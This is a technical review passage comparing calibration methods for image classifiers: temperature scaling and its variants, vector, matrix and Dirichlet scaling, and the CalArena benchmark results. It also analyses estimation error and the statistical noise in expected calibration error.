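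Small calibration sets are common in medicine. *Using deep learning for predicting cleansing quality of colon capsule endoscopy images* (2026) combines linear and entropy-based scaling, but its entropy part is a small network that reads the classifier's internal features. The calibration set had only 99 images, and the smallest of the three networks tried had 16 hidden units. Even with 100 input features, that network would have 1,633 parameters. Training stopped early to limit overfitting, but a rule with two parameters would have been safer for so few images.

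### Temperatures from internal features

The logits reduce a classifier's information about an image to one number per class, so they may omit signs that the image is unusual. Some methods therefore use information from before the logits. *Local Temperature Scaling for Probability Calibration* (2020) deals with segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel, and lets the temperature vary between images or between pixels.

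Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, compute the temperature from the features that the classifier passes to its last layer. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it, turns the features into a short code v. During training, the codes of each class gather around a normal distribution of their own. The method then measures how well the code fits each class's distribution and passes the K results to a small network:

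$$T = g_\theta\bigl(\log p_1(v), \dots, \log p_K(v)\bigr)$$

Here pₖ is the density of the distribution for class k. Joy and colleagues had noticed that misclassified CIFAR-10 images tended to lie far from the centre of their class, so a poor fit suggests that the image may be misclassified.

The autoencoder and the temperature network are trained together on the calibration set, with log loss as the temperature network's objective. A lower temperature reduces the loss on images the classifier gets right, and a higher one usually reduces it on images the classifier gets wrong. The temperature network therefore has to learn which images the classifier is likely to get wrong.

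The table gives average ECEs over several training runs. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes:

| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | Single temperature | Feature-based temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 2.15% | 0.93% | 0.76% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 3.75% | 1.41% | 1.13% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 5.76% | 3.76% | 2.95% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Wide ResNet | 7.54% | 6.28% | 5.18% |
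| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 8.92% | 7.64% | 4.51% |

The choice of loss can't explain this advantage, since Joy and colleagues chose the single temperature by ECE and trained their own method on log loss. But some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the spread across runs was 0.43 points with a single temperature and 0.60 with the feature-based one. Both corrections raised the ECE of a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with the Brier score. Computed with equal-count bins, its ECE was 1.50% before correction, 1.94% with a single temperature and 1.61% with the feature-based one.

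The temperatures are plausible. On CIFAR-10, the method generally assigned higher temperatures to pictures of animals than to pictures of vehicles, which are easier to classify, and it assigned higher temperatures to misclassified images than to correctly classified ones.

The feature-based temperature also improved the ranking of images by confidence. Joy and colleagues measured a classifier's accuracy on the predictions that remain after it rejects the least confident ones, averaged over all rejection rates. For the ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, the score was 79.8 before correction, 79.6 with a single temperature and 81.3 with the feature-based one.

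### Two methods from 2026

Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, return to a rule with two parameters. They compute an image's quantile q, the share of calibration images whose confidence is no higher than its own, and set

$$T = a(1 - q) + b, \qquad a, b > 0$$

With a = 1 and b = 0.8, the least confident images get a temperature of 1.8, an image in the middle gets 1.3, and the most confident ones get 0.8. Chakraborty and colleagues fit both numbers by log loss. The ECEs below come from five of their 15 experiments on CIFAR and ImageNet:

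| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | Single temperature | Quantile-based temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1.71% | 1.23% | 0.31% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 8.62% | 5.32% | 2.56% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B | 10.79% | 9.43% | 2.26% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.71% | 2.26% | 1.58% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 5.77% | 3.28% | 2.49% |

The method beat the single temperature in all 15 experiments, and every other method tested in 14. However, the single temperature did surprisingly badly on the CIFAR-100 Vision Transformer (ViT-B), leaving 9.43 of the original 10.79 points. That could happen if the network was overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. A solver that stopped too early, like the one in the original public code, would also produce this result.

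Chakraborty and colleagues also let the line relating temperature to confidence bend at several quantiles, but this barely lowered the ECE. For the same Vision Transformer, the ECE was 2.26% with a straight line and 2.25%, 2.24% and 2.25% with two, four and ten segments.

The direction of the line may matter more than its shape. Because a must be positive, the quantile rule's temperature always falls as confidence rises. Frenkel and Goldberger found the opposite for a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, where the most confident predictions needed the highest temperatures. The quantile rule can't represent that pattern, and its closest approximation is a single temperature for all images. With two classes, ensemble temperature scaling has the reverse limitation, because its equivalent temperature never falls as confidence rises. A network that computes the temperature can learn either pattern.

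All these methods need labelled calibration images, but *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sets a temperature for each image without them. It uses CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a cat". Test-time prompt tuning adjusts these texts for each new image to make the model's predictions on altered copies of the image more certain. This raises accuracy slightly but makes the model overconfident.

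The original CLIP is fairly well calibrated, so Liang and colleagues use its confidence as the target. For each image, they choose the temperature that minimises

$$\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i \in \Omega} \bigl(c_i(T) - c_i^{0}\bigr)^2$$

Here Ω is a set of altered copies on which the tuned model is relatively certain, cᵢ(T) is the tuned model's confidence on copy i after scaling, and cᵢ⁰ is the original model's confidence on the same copy.

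| Average over 11 datasets | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 63.95% | 4.33% |
| With prompt tuning | 65.19% | 11.30% |
| With prompt tuning and a temperature per image | 65.19% | 4.28% |

The correction keeps the accuracy gained from tuning and brings the ECE back to about its original level. Four methods that change the tuning itself had similar or somewhat higher ECEs, between 4.31% and 5.23%, but lost at least half of the accuracy gain.

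The result depends on how well calibrated the original model is. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, prompt tuning had lowered the ECE from 5.91% to 4.36%. Matching the original model's confidence raised it to 6.13%.

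## The variants compared on the same image predictions

Most of the experiments described so far come from the people who proposed the method being tested, and they used different networks, calibration sets and bins. To compare the methods themselves, one has to apply all of them to the same stored predictions. The table lists what each method fits:

| Method | Parameters, CIFAR-100 | Parameters, ImageNet | Can the predicted class change? | What can vary |
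|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | No | Nothing: one temperature for all images and classes |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 3 | 3 | No | The strength of the correction at different confidence levels, within limits |
| Parameterised temperature scaling | 91 | 91 | No | The temperature of each image |
| Diagonal order-preserving map | Depends on the network size | About 140 | No | The slope for logits of different sizes |
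| Class temperatures, predicted-class form | 100 | 1,000 | No | The temperature for each predicted class |
| Class temperatures, per-logit form | 100 | 1,000 | Yes | The multiplier of each class |
| Vector scaling, structured vector scaling | 200 | 2,000 | Yes | The multiplier and offset of each class |
| Matrix scaling, Dirichlet calibration, structured matrix scaling | 10,100 | 1,001,000 | Yes | Also the effect of each logit on the other classes |

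The parameter counts exclude the single temperature that the structured methods fit beforehand. When the three matrix methods all start from log-probabilities, they differ mainly in their penalties.

### CalArena's 20 image experiments

The largest comparison is CalArena, a benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments that Berta and colleagues published in May 2026. It scores each method by how much the method lowers the Brier score on test data. Twenty of the experiments are multi-class image problems, using ten networks and six datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, birds, skin lesions and retinal scans. The predictions come from the collections that Kull and colleagues released in 2019 and Hekler and colleagues in 2025.

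The table gives average improvements, so larger numbers are better. The Brier score and log loss are multiplied by 100, and ECE and accuracy are in percentage points:

| Method | Brier score | Log loss | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 5.17 | 57.67 | 8.87 | 0.83 |
| Vector scaling | 4.83 | 49.19 | 8.52 | 0.62 |
| Structured vector scaling | 4.80 | 56.52 | 8.84 | 0.54 |
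| Temperature scaling | 4.09 | 53.69 | 8.58 | 0 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 4.06 | 53.87 | 8.58 | 0 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.06 | 21.01 | 3.06 | −1.33 |
| Matrix scaling | −10.12 | −762.82 | −4.21 | −4.39 |

How well temperature scaling compares with the other variants depends on the metric. It achieves 97% of structured matrix scaling's improvement in ECE, 93% in log loss and 79% in Brier score. Vector scaling improves the Brier score by 18% more than temperature scaling does, but its ECE is very slightly worse, so ECE alone doesn't show the benefit of the extra parameters.

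A correction can also lower ECE while making the predictions worse. Replacing each class's probabilities with averages over equal-count bins lowered ECE by 6.69 points but cut accuracy by 10.92 points and worsened the Brier score.

The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at ±1.82 for structured matrix scaling's Brier score and ±1.60 for temperature scaling's. Their width largely reflects differences between networks, since every reasonable method greatly improves a badly calibrated network, so the overlap between the two intervals doesn't mean the methods perform equally well. Berta and colleagues therefore also compute a win rate, the share of competing methods that a method beats on the same experiment. Structured matrix scaling had a win rate of nearly 0.95 against 18 other corrections and the uncorrected network, so it beat about 18 of the 19 on a typical experiment.

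CalArena favours structured matrix scaling in two ways. The method's designers also built the benchmark, and Berta and colleagues supply all the implementations through their own software package. CalArena also runs every method with fixed settings, which suits structured matrix scaling because its penalty is designed to work without tuning. As in the tabular study, fixed settings put Dirichlet calibration at a disadvantage, so its improvement of 0.06 is a fair estimate only of what it achieves without tuning.

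However, Berta and colleagues chose the penalty formula using tabular data, so they did not tune it to these images. They also published the predictions and code, so anyone can add a method and rerun the benchmark.

### Eight networks on ImageNet

CalArena treats ImageNet separately, with eight networks and without the full-matrix methods. The units are the same as before:

| Method | Brier score | Log loss | ECE |
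|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.42 | 2.57 | 3.84 |
| Structured vector scaling | 0.33 | 4.10 | 3.21 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.32 | 4.00 | 3.20 |
| Platt scaling, one class at a time | 0.11 | 0.90 | 2.89 |
| Vector scaling | 0.00 | −4.28 | 2.67 |

There is much less room for improvement here, and temperature scaling improves the Brier score by about a thirteenth of its average improvement in the other image experiments. Structured vector scaling has 2,000 more parameters but does almost exactly as well, because its penalty keeps it close to a single temperature.

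Ensemble temperature scaling has the best Brier score, with a win rate of almost 1, so it beat nearly every other method on nearly every network. But it improves log loss on the test images only about two-thirds as much as temperature scaling does. This is puzzling because temperature scaling is a special case of the ensemble, with all the weight on the scaled prediction. If both methods minimise log loss, the ensemble can't do worse on the calibration images, and its three parameters should hardly overfit thousands of them.

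The loss used for fitting may explain why the ensemble leads on the Brier score but is weak on log loss. Berta and colleagues describe a fit by log loss, but they adapted the code of Zhang and colleagues, who fitted the ensemble by squared error in their own experiments. Squared error is the Brier score, so fitting by it would favour that score over log loss. A solver that stopped before reaching the minimum could also explain the weak log loss, but it would less easily explain the lead on the Brier score. Either way, the result is a reason to try the ensemble on ImageNet, but someone who cares about log loss should check it on held-out data first.

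### How much one temperature achieves

In *Structured Matrix Scaling*, Berta and colleagues give results for individual networks, using the 2019 collection. The table shows how much each method lowered the log loss on test images, so a negative number means the loss rose. The last column divides temperature scaling's reduction by the largest reduction in the row. ResNet-110 SD is a ResNet-110 trained with randomly skipped layers.

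| Dataset and network | Temperature | Vector | Structured vector | Matrix | Dirichlet | Structured matrix | Temperature's share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-40 | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.208 | 0.203 | 0.206 | 0.209 | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | 0.023 | 0.076 | 0.073 | 0.077 | 0.076 | 0.080 | 29% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.149 | 0.150 | 0.151 | 0.146 | 0.149 | 0.155 | 96% |
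| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 SD | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.121 | 0.130 | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-32 | 0.191 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.189 | 0.192 | 0.201 | 95% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-40 | 0.961 | 0.958 | 0.967 | −28.98 | −1.075 | 0.970 | 99% |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet-5 | 0.134 | 0.266 | 0.219 | −8.20 | −0.166 | 0.273 | 49% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.602 | 0.598 | 0.608 | −35.36 | −0.400 | 0.608 | 99% |
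| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 SD | 0.410 | 0.421 | 0.423 | −37.59 | −1.201 | 0.437 | 94% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet-32 | 0.858 | 0.851 | 0.864 | −25.52 | −0.540 | 0.869 | 99% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 0.035 | −0.007 | 0.037 | not fitted | not fitted | not fitted | 95% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.047 | 0.015 | 0.049 | not fitted | not fitted | not fitted | 96% |

Except on the two LeNets, a single temperature achieves between 94% and 99% of the best reduction. For DenseNet-40 on CIFAR-100, it achieves 0.961 out of 0.970, which makes the geometric mean of the true class's probability 2.6 times as high. The remaining 0.009 would raise that mean by another 1%, which would matter in few applications.

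For LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10, by contrast, temperature scaling lowers log loss by only 0.023 out of a possible 0.080. Structured vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier and offset, lowers it by 0.073, so these per-class parameters account for most of the missing improvement. On CIFAR-100, the best method raises the typical probability of the true class by 15% more than temperature scaling does. The penalty in structured vector scaling seems too strong there, because vector scaling without a penalty lowers log loss by 0.266, compared with 0.219 for the structured version.

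Over the ten CIFAR networks, structured matrix scaling lowers the log loss by an average of 0.027 more than temperature scaling does, but the two LeNet-5 networks account for nearly three-quarters of that difference. The average therefore depends heavily on how many old, small networks the benchmark contains.

Berta and colleagues report one figure per fit, without error bars, and a difference of 0.002 means little by itself. But structured vector scaling has a lower log loss than temperature scaling on all 12 networks, so the small gains are probably real. The CIFAR results do not independently support CalArena's results, because CalArena takes many of its image predictions from the same collection.

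### Four temperature methods in 2023

CalArena leaves out class-based (per-logit) and parameterised temperatures. An older test, by Jung and colleagues in 2023, compared both with single and ensemble temperatures on ten networks, again using logits from the 2019 collection.

Jung and colleagues fitted each method twice. One fit used ordinary log loss, and the other used their own version, which gives more weight to classes with an above-average loss. The table gives ECEs averaged over the networks:

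| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | All ten networks | All ten, weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.72% | 18.57% | 6.13% | 10.54% | – |
| Single temperature | 0.87% | 1.55% | 2.02% | 1.37% | 1.18% |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.87% | 1.56% | 2.01% | 1.37% | 1.17% |
| Parameterised temperature scaling | 0.86% | 1.49% | 2.01% | 1.34% | 1.16% |
| Class temperatures | 0.98% | 1.56% | 2.31% | 1.48% | 1.12% |

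With ordinary log loss, the first three methods are practically tied. Parameterised temperature scaling had a lower ECE than a single temperature on eight of the ten networks, but never by more than 0.09 percentage points. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Tomani and colleagues. For a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, they got an ECE of 2.18% with a single temperature and 0.52% with parameterised temperature scaling, while Jung and colleagues got 2.07% and 2.08%.

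The training loss probably explains part of the gap. Jung and colleagues used log loss with a penalty on the network's weights, which may have kept the temperatures of different images close together. Tomani and colleagues used the ECE-like loss or the squared error.

Log loss and ECE can move in opposite directions while a temperature network trains. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* reports an example in which its margin-based network was trained on log loss for a Vision Transformer on ImageNet. The log loss kept falling for 80 rounds of training, but the ECE started rising after round 30 and ended 8% higher than at round 30.

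The tie between the single temperature and the ensemble has a simpler possible cause. Zhang and colleagues average probabilities, but the formula that Jung and colleagues print averages logits:

$$w_1\,\frac{z}{T} + w_2\,z + \frac{w_3}{K} = \Bigl(\frac{w_1}{T} + w_2\Bigr)z + \frac{w_3}{K}$$

The last term adds the same constant to every logit, so the softmax cancels it. This leaves the original logits multiplied by one number, which is ordinary temperature scaling. If their code follows the printed formula, they compared temperature scaling with itself, and the result does not measure the performance of the real ensemble.

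Changing the loss made more difference than changing the method. The weighted loss lowered the single temperature's ECE by 0.19 points, whereas replacing the single temperature with a network lowered it by only 0.03. With the weighted loss, class temperatures went from the worst average to the best. Jung and colleagues were promoting the weighted loss, and they report a single ECE for each fit, so the exact ranking deserves little weight. They also report a CIFAR calibration set of 25,000 images, five times the usual number. If that is right, scarce data is unlikely to explain why class temperatures did poorly with ordinary log loss.

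### A tuned comparison on newer predictions

*Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (Zhao, Zhan and Shen, August 2026) uses different predictions for its comparison and tunes the competing methods. It proposes a close relative of the diagonal order-preserving map, which applies one curve to every logit. A small network supplies the curve, and during fitting a partner network is trained to recover each original logit from its new value. This is possible only if different logits never get the same new value, so training pushes the curve towards a steadily rising shape. Training doesn't guarantee that shape, but accuracy stayed the same in all the paper's tests.

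The table gives ECE and log loss with 5,000 calibration images, averaged over five runs. The CIFAR network is a ResNet-50 and the ImageNet network a ResNet-152:

| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 log loss | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 log loss | ImageNet ECE | ImageNet log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.09% | 0.20 | 11.88% | 0.98 | 12.83% | 0.87 |
| Single temperature | 1.69% | 0.17 | 4.67% | 0.91 | 2.77% | 0.75 |
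| Ensemble temperature scaling | 1.64% | 0.17 | 2.72% | 0.90 | 2.79% | 0.75 |
| Parameterised temperature scaling | 0.69% | 0.16 | 2.59% | 0.89 | 2.66% | 0.74 |
| Vector scaling | 0.91% | 0.16 | 4.96% | 0.89 | 10.94% | 2.40 |
| Matrix scaling | 0.89% | 0.16 | 4.05% | 0.83 | 12.83% | 0.87 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.91% | 0.16 | 1.96% | 0.98 | 3.62% | 1.00 |
| Diagonal order-preserving map | 0.66% | 0.15 | 2.48% | 0.79 | 0.56% | 0.67 |
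| Invertible transformation | 0.60% | 0.15 | 1.67% | 0.79 | 0.39% | 0.67 |

On CIFAR-100, matrix scaling has a lower log loss than a single temperature when a search chooses its settings. In CalArena's image experiments, which used fixed settings, it made predictions much worse. On ImageNet, the search chose settings for matrix scaling that left the network's probabilities unchanged. Vector scaling, which has no regularization here, raises the ImageNet log loss from 0.87 to 2.40. With only 500 calibration images, its ECE on ImageNet reaches 43.44%.

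The search picked the settings with the lowest ECE, which can leave log loss unimproved. On CIFAR-100, Dirichlet calibration has less than half the ECE of a single temperature, but its log loss is no better than that of the uncalibrated predictions.

On these networks, temperature scaling achieves a smaller share of the best method's improvement than in the earlier table. It lowers the log loss by 0.07 on CIFAR-100, where the best method lowers it by 0.19, and by 0.12 on ImageNet, where the best method lowers it by 0.20. Those shares are 37% and 60%, compared with 94% to 99% in the earlier table. One reason is that the earlier table contains no curved maps. Temperature, vector and matrix scaling are all linear in the log-probabilities, so a share of the best improvement among them doesn't measure how much a curve could add. CalArena tests curves that correct each class's probability separately.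 One of them, spline calibration, improved the average Brier score slightly more than temperature scaling did in the 20 image experiments. But CalArena leaves out the order-preserving maps of Rahimi and colleagues and of Qian and colleagues, which Berta and colleagues found too slow to run on the whole benchmark.

The results also depend on the network. In the tests by Rahimi and colleagues, the diagonal map had a slightly higher log loss than a single temperature on both of the older CIFAR-100 networks shown earlier, whereas in this comparison its log loss is 0.12 lower. Such a large reversal needs confirmation from researchers who aren't promoting a competing method, ideally in a test that also includes structured matrix scaling, which this comparison omits.

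## Why the scores come out close on CIFAR and ImageNet

On most of the older CIFAR and ImageNet networks, a single temperature achieves at least 94% of the log loss reduction of the best linear correction, even though some linear corrections have thousands of parameters. Perhaps there is little else to correct, because the logits are mostly wrong by one common factor. Or the extra parameters may correct real errors but introduce about as much error, because a few thousand images are too few to estimate them well. The scores may also be close partly because ECE, the usual measure, is noisy and ignores every probability except the largest. These explanations are compatible, and there is some evidence for each.

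### One error shared by all images and classes

Multiplying all the weights and biases in a network's last layer by 1.1 multiplies every logit of every image by 1.1. Once the network classifies almost all its training images correctly, this change lowers the training loss, so training tends to inflate the logits. Guo and colleagues found that as a network trained on CIFAR-100, the best temperature rose throughout and the entropy of the uncorrected predictions fell steadily. If inflation were the only error, dividing the logits by one temperature would remove it.

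The other corrections can do the same, because they include temperature scaling as a special case or, like the softplus map, can come very close to it. When most of the improvement comes from removing a common factor, all these methods can achieve that part, and they differ only in any further improvement they make.

That addition is often small. On the 14 deep networks that Kull and colleagues tested, correction lowered log loss and per-class calibration error by over 30% on average. Switching from Dirichlet calibration to matrix scaling on raw logits, with tuned penalties for both, lowered them by less than 1%. The fitted parameters also suggest a similar scaling factor across classes. Guo and colleagues found nearly constant multipliers in vector scaling, and many of the Dirichlet corrections were close to a single temperature.

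A common factor describes some networks well, but the same experiments also found errors in others that no common factor can explain. After temperature scaling, a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 still gave systematically too high a probability to one class and too low a probability to another. On this network, Dirichlet calibration's per-class calibration error was 40% lower than temperature scaling's, though its log loss was only 5% lower (0.182 against 0.191). On the two LeNets, a single temperature reduced log loss by less than half as much as the best method did. In the August 2026 comparison, curved maps did much better than a temperature on newer predictions for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

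Inflated logits also don't fully explain overconfidence. Mattei and Loureiro point out that modern networks can overfit without losing accuracy on new data. They also cite theoretical work on logistic regression with many inputs, in which calibration doesn't simply get worse as the number of parameters grows.

### What each extra parameter costs

A correction fitted to a finite calibration set always misses the best parameters by some amount, and the misses add up. For temperature scaling, let β* be the inverse temperature with the lowest expected log loss on new images, and let β̂ be the fitted one. Near its minimum the expected loss is roughly a parabola:

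$$L(\hat\beta) \approx L(\beta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}V(\hat\beta - \beta^*)^2$$

Here V is the curvature, which equals the average variance of the logits. The standard error of the fitted value is about 1/√(nV), so its squared error averages 1/(nV), and the expected extra loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}V \cdot \frac{1}{nV} = \frac{1}{2n}$$

The curvature cancels. A sharply curved loss punishes a miss more, but it also makes the miss smaller.

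With p parameters, the curvature becomes a p × p matrix H. One can switch to new coordinates, each a combination of the original parameters, in which H is diagonal and the errors are uncorrelated. Each coordinate then adds 1/(2n), and together they add

$$\frac{p}{2n}$$

This standard approximation assumes that the calibration and test images are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the solver reaches the minimum of the unpenalized log loss. It also requires enough images per parameter to keep the errors small, because the parabola describes the loss poorly when they are large. Finally, some setting of the parameters must give the true probabilities. If none does, the expected excess loss is tr(H⁻¹J)/(2n), where J is the covariance matrix of the slopes from single images. This can be larger or smaller than p/(2n).

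The table gives the approximate cost for the calibration sets of Guo and colleagues. It leaves out redundant parameters, whose effect the softmax cancels:

| | CIFAR-10, 5,000 images | CIFAR-100, 5,000 images | ImageNet, 25,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |
| Vector scaling | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Matrix scaling | 0.010 | 1.0 | 20 |

Extra parameters lower the test loss only if the errors they correct are worth more than this.

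On ImageNet the estimate is close to the measured differences. *Structured Matrix Scaling* (Berta et al.) reports that vector scaling reduced log loss by 0.042 less than temperature scaling on a DenseNet-161 and by 0.032 less on a ResNet-152. The approximation gives 0.040. This comparison is a rough calculation that does not appear in any of the papers, and it assumes that the stored predictions follow the usual split, with 25,000 images for calibration. With half as many, the estimate would be 0.080 and would no longer match the measurements.

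If the estimate is right, vector scaling's 2,000 parameters corrected almost nothing on these two networks. For the ResNet-152, subtracting the shortfall from the estimated effect of overfitting leaves a benefit of 0.008. Vector scaling would then need about 125,000 calibration images to match temperature scaling, and the whole ImageNet validation set has only 50,000.

Penalties remove the shortfall, as one would expect if estimation error caused it. Structured vector scaling did about as well as a temperature on both networks, and with so many classes its penalty makes any other result unlikely. With 25,000 images, the penalty on an offset b is 0.04b², which has a second derivative of 0.08. The second derivative of the log loss is at most about 0.001, because each of the 1,000 classes has an average probability of 0.001. The penalty therefore shrinks an offset to roughly an eightieth of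 the value the data alone would give.

On CIFAR-10, matrix scaling without a penalty had a higher log loss than structured matrix scaling on all five networks, by 0.003 to 0.014, with an average of 0.009. This average roughly agrees with the estimated increase of 0.010 from estimation error. The agreement is only rough because the penalty in structured matrix scaling doesn't remove all the estimation error and also prevents some useful corrections.

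On CIFAR-100, excluding LeNet, vector scaling scored between 0.007 worse and 0.011 better than temperature scaling. If its extra parameters worsened its score by the estimated 0.020, they must also have improved it by between 0.013 and 0.031 by correcting errors. The two methods would then score alike because the gain and loss nearly cancel, even though a single temperature was not enough to calibrate the networks.

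Some ImageNet results don't match the estimate. In 2017, vector scaling almost tied with temperature scaling on DenseNet-161 and fell short by 0.009 on ResNet-152. The estimated harm from overfitting, 0.040, should have produced larger shortfalls, unless the solver stopped before the multipliers could fit the noise. In CalArena, the average shortfall over eight ImageNet networks was 0.083, about twice the estimate. Some of those networks may have had smaller calibration sets. Hekler and colleagues, who supplied part of the benchmark's predictions, fitted their ImageNet corrections on about 5,000 images, for which the estimate would be 0.20.

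### Where the estimate fails

For matrix scaling on CIFAR-100, the approximation gives an increase in log loss of 1.0, but Berta and colleagues measured increases of between 8 and 38. With 9,999 effective parameters and 5,000 images, the errors are too large for the parabola to describe the loss.

Matrix scaling has so many parameters that it may be able to classify every calibration image correctly. If it can, the calibration loss has no minimum, because multiplying W and b by ever larger numbers keeps lowering it towards zero. As the probabilities approach 0 and 1, the curvature of the loss also approaches zero, so the loss barely constrains the parameters.

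On the test images, the log loss of the ResNet-110 rose from about 1.7 to 37. If matrix scaling misclassified 40% of the test images, close to the 39% in the 2017 experiment, the misclassified images would have an average log loss of about 93, which corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰ for the true class.

On the five CIFAR-100 networks that Guo and colleagues tested, matrix scaling's log loss was on average 1.1 higher than temperature scaling's. This is much closer to the estimate, but only by accident, because their solver had probably stopped well short of the minimum.

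The approximation can fail even when images outnumber parameters. In the August 2026 comparison, which used 5,000 calibration images for ImageNet, the approximation gives an increase in log loss of 0.20 for vector scaling, but its log loss was actually 1.65 higher than temperature scaling's. With only five images per class, the errors in the fitted parameters are too large for the approximation to hold.

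### The noise in ECE

A perfectly calibrated network doesn't have a measured ECE of zero. In a bin of m images with average confidence c, the accuracy differs from c by chance, with a standard deviation of about √(c(1−c)/m). The average absolute size of a normally distributed error is 0.8 times its standard deviation, so for n test images the expected ECE is

$$\text{ECE}_0 \approx \frac{0.8}{n}\sum_{b} \sqrt{m_b\, c_b(1-c_b)}$$

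where the sum runs over the bins.

Suppose a calibrated network has 75% accuracy on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100, and its ECE is measured with 15 bins of equal width. The top bin holds 4,500 images with an average confidence of 0.985, and the rest are spread evenly over the 11 bins between 0.2 and 0.93. Chance alone produces a gap between accuracy and confidence of about 0.1 percentage points in the top bin and 1.1 to 1.8 points in each of the others. The expected ECE is 0.9%, and the measured ECE would vary by about 0.2 points from one test set to another.

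After correction, many CIFAR-100 networks score close to this floor. In the 2017 experiments, temperature scaling and vector scaling both left ECEs between 0.9% and 1.3% on three of the five networks, differing by less than 0.1 points on each. For a CIFAR-10 network that is 94% accurate and very confident about most images, a similar calculation gives a floor of about 0.5%. The DenseNet-40 tested on CIFAR-10 in 2017 had an ECE of 0.33% after temperature scaling, lower than a perfectly calibrated network would typically score.

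The noise also compresses real differences. In a bin of 500 images with a confidence of 0.7, the average gap is 1.6 points for a calibrated network and 2.4 points for a network whose confidence is wrong by 2 points. A true difference of 2 points therefore shrinks to 0.8 or less in the score.

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that the usual estimate is too high even when the true error of the binned predictions is zero. The size of this bias can differ between models, so comparing their scores can be misleading even though both contain the same kind of error. The paper suggests subtracting an estimate of the bias, but calls this correction a heuristic for absolute gaps, which ECE uses.

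Binning can also make ECE too low, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) distinguishes this binning bias from the bias caused by having finitely many images. Using more bins reduces the binning bias but increases the other. In the CIFAR-100 example, 100 bins with equal numbers of images would raise the floor from 0.9% to about 2.4%. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) simulated predictions with a known calibration error and found that the number of bins that minimises the total bias grows with the sample size.

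*V-ECE* (2026) avoids the upward bias by fitting a recalibration function on some of the data and measuring how much it improves the predictions on the rest. If the function fits poorly, the estimate is too low.

Noise is not the whole explanation, however. Competing corrections use the same test images, so part of the chance error is common to both scores, and a difference of 0.1 points is more reliable than the spread of 0.2 points suggests. The direction of the differences is also fairly consistent. Comparing temperature and vector scaling on the 15 image experiments of Guo and colleagues gives these counts:

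| Measure | Temperature better | Vector better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Test error | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Log loss | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest gap in any bin | 7 | 7 | 1 |

If each ECE comparison were a coin toss, a given method would win 13 or more of the 15 only about 0.4% of the time. The experiments aren't fully independent, since several networks share a test set, but temperature scaling probably had a small, real advantage in ECE. On ImageNet, with 25,000 test images, sampling noise alone would produce an ECE of about 0.6%. The corrected networks had ECEs of around 2%, so both methods had left miscalibration that ECE could detect.

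In the other rows, the choice of measure strongly affects which method looks better. The largest gap in any bin is especially unstable. For a ResNet-110, it was 8.6% with temperature scaling and 27.4% with vector scaling on CIFAR-10, but 4.7% and 2.5% on CIFAR-100. Guo and colleagues warn that this measure is very sensitive to the choice of bins. Kull and colleagues found that Dirichlet calibration had a lower per-class calibration error than temperature scaling but a higher log loss on four of their six CIFAR-100 networks. A 2019 study by Nixon and colleagues, which Berta and colleagues cite in CalArena, also found that the choice of calibration measure can change which corrections seem to work.

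In an extreme case from CalArena's ImageNet experiments, replacing each class's probability with an average over ten equal-count bins lowered ECE by 2.84 points, slightly more than vector scaling did, but cut accuracy by 74 points. With 25,000 calibration images, the top bin for each class would contain 2,500 images, of which at most about 25 belong to the class. Every class's probability is then at most about 1% before rescaling, and many classes tie for the highest. Accuracy is therefore poor, but confidence is low enough to match it, so ECE still falls.

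### The classes below the top

ECE measures only the probability of the predicted class. To see how much this leaves out, one can split the log loss of a misclassified image into two parts. If c is the confidence and y the true class,

$$-\log p_y = -\log(1-c) - \log\frac{p_y}{1-c}$$

The first part depends only on the confidence c, and the second on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. For a correctly classified image, the log loss is −log c, so that division doesn't affect it.

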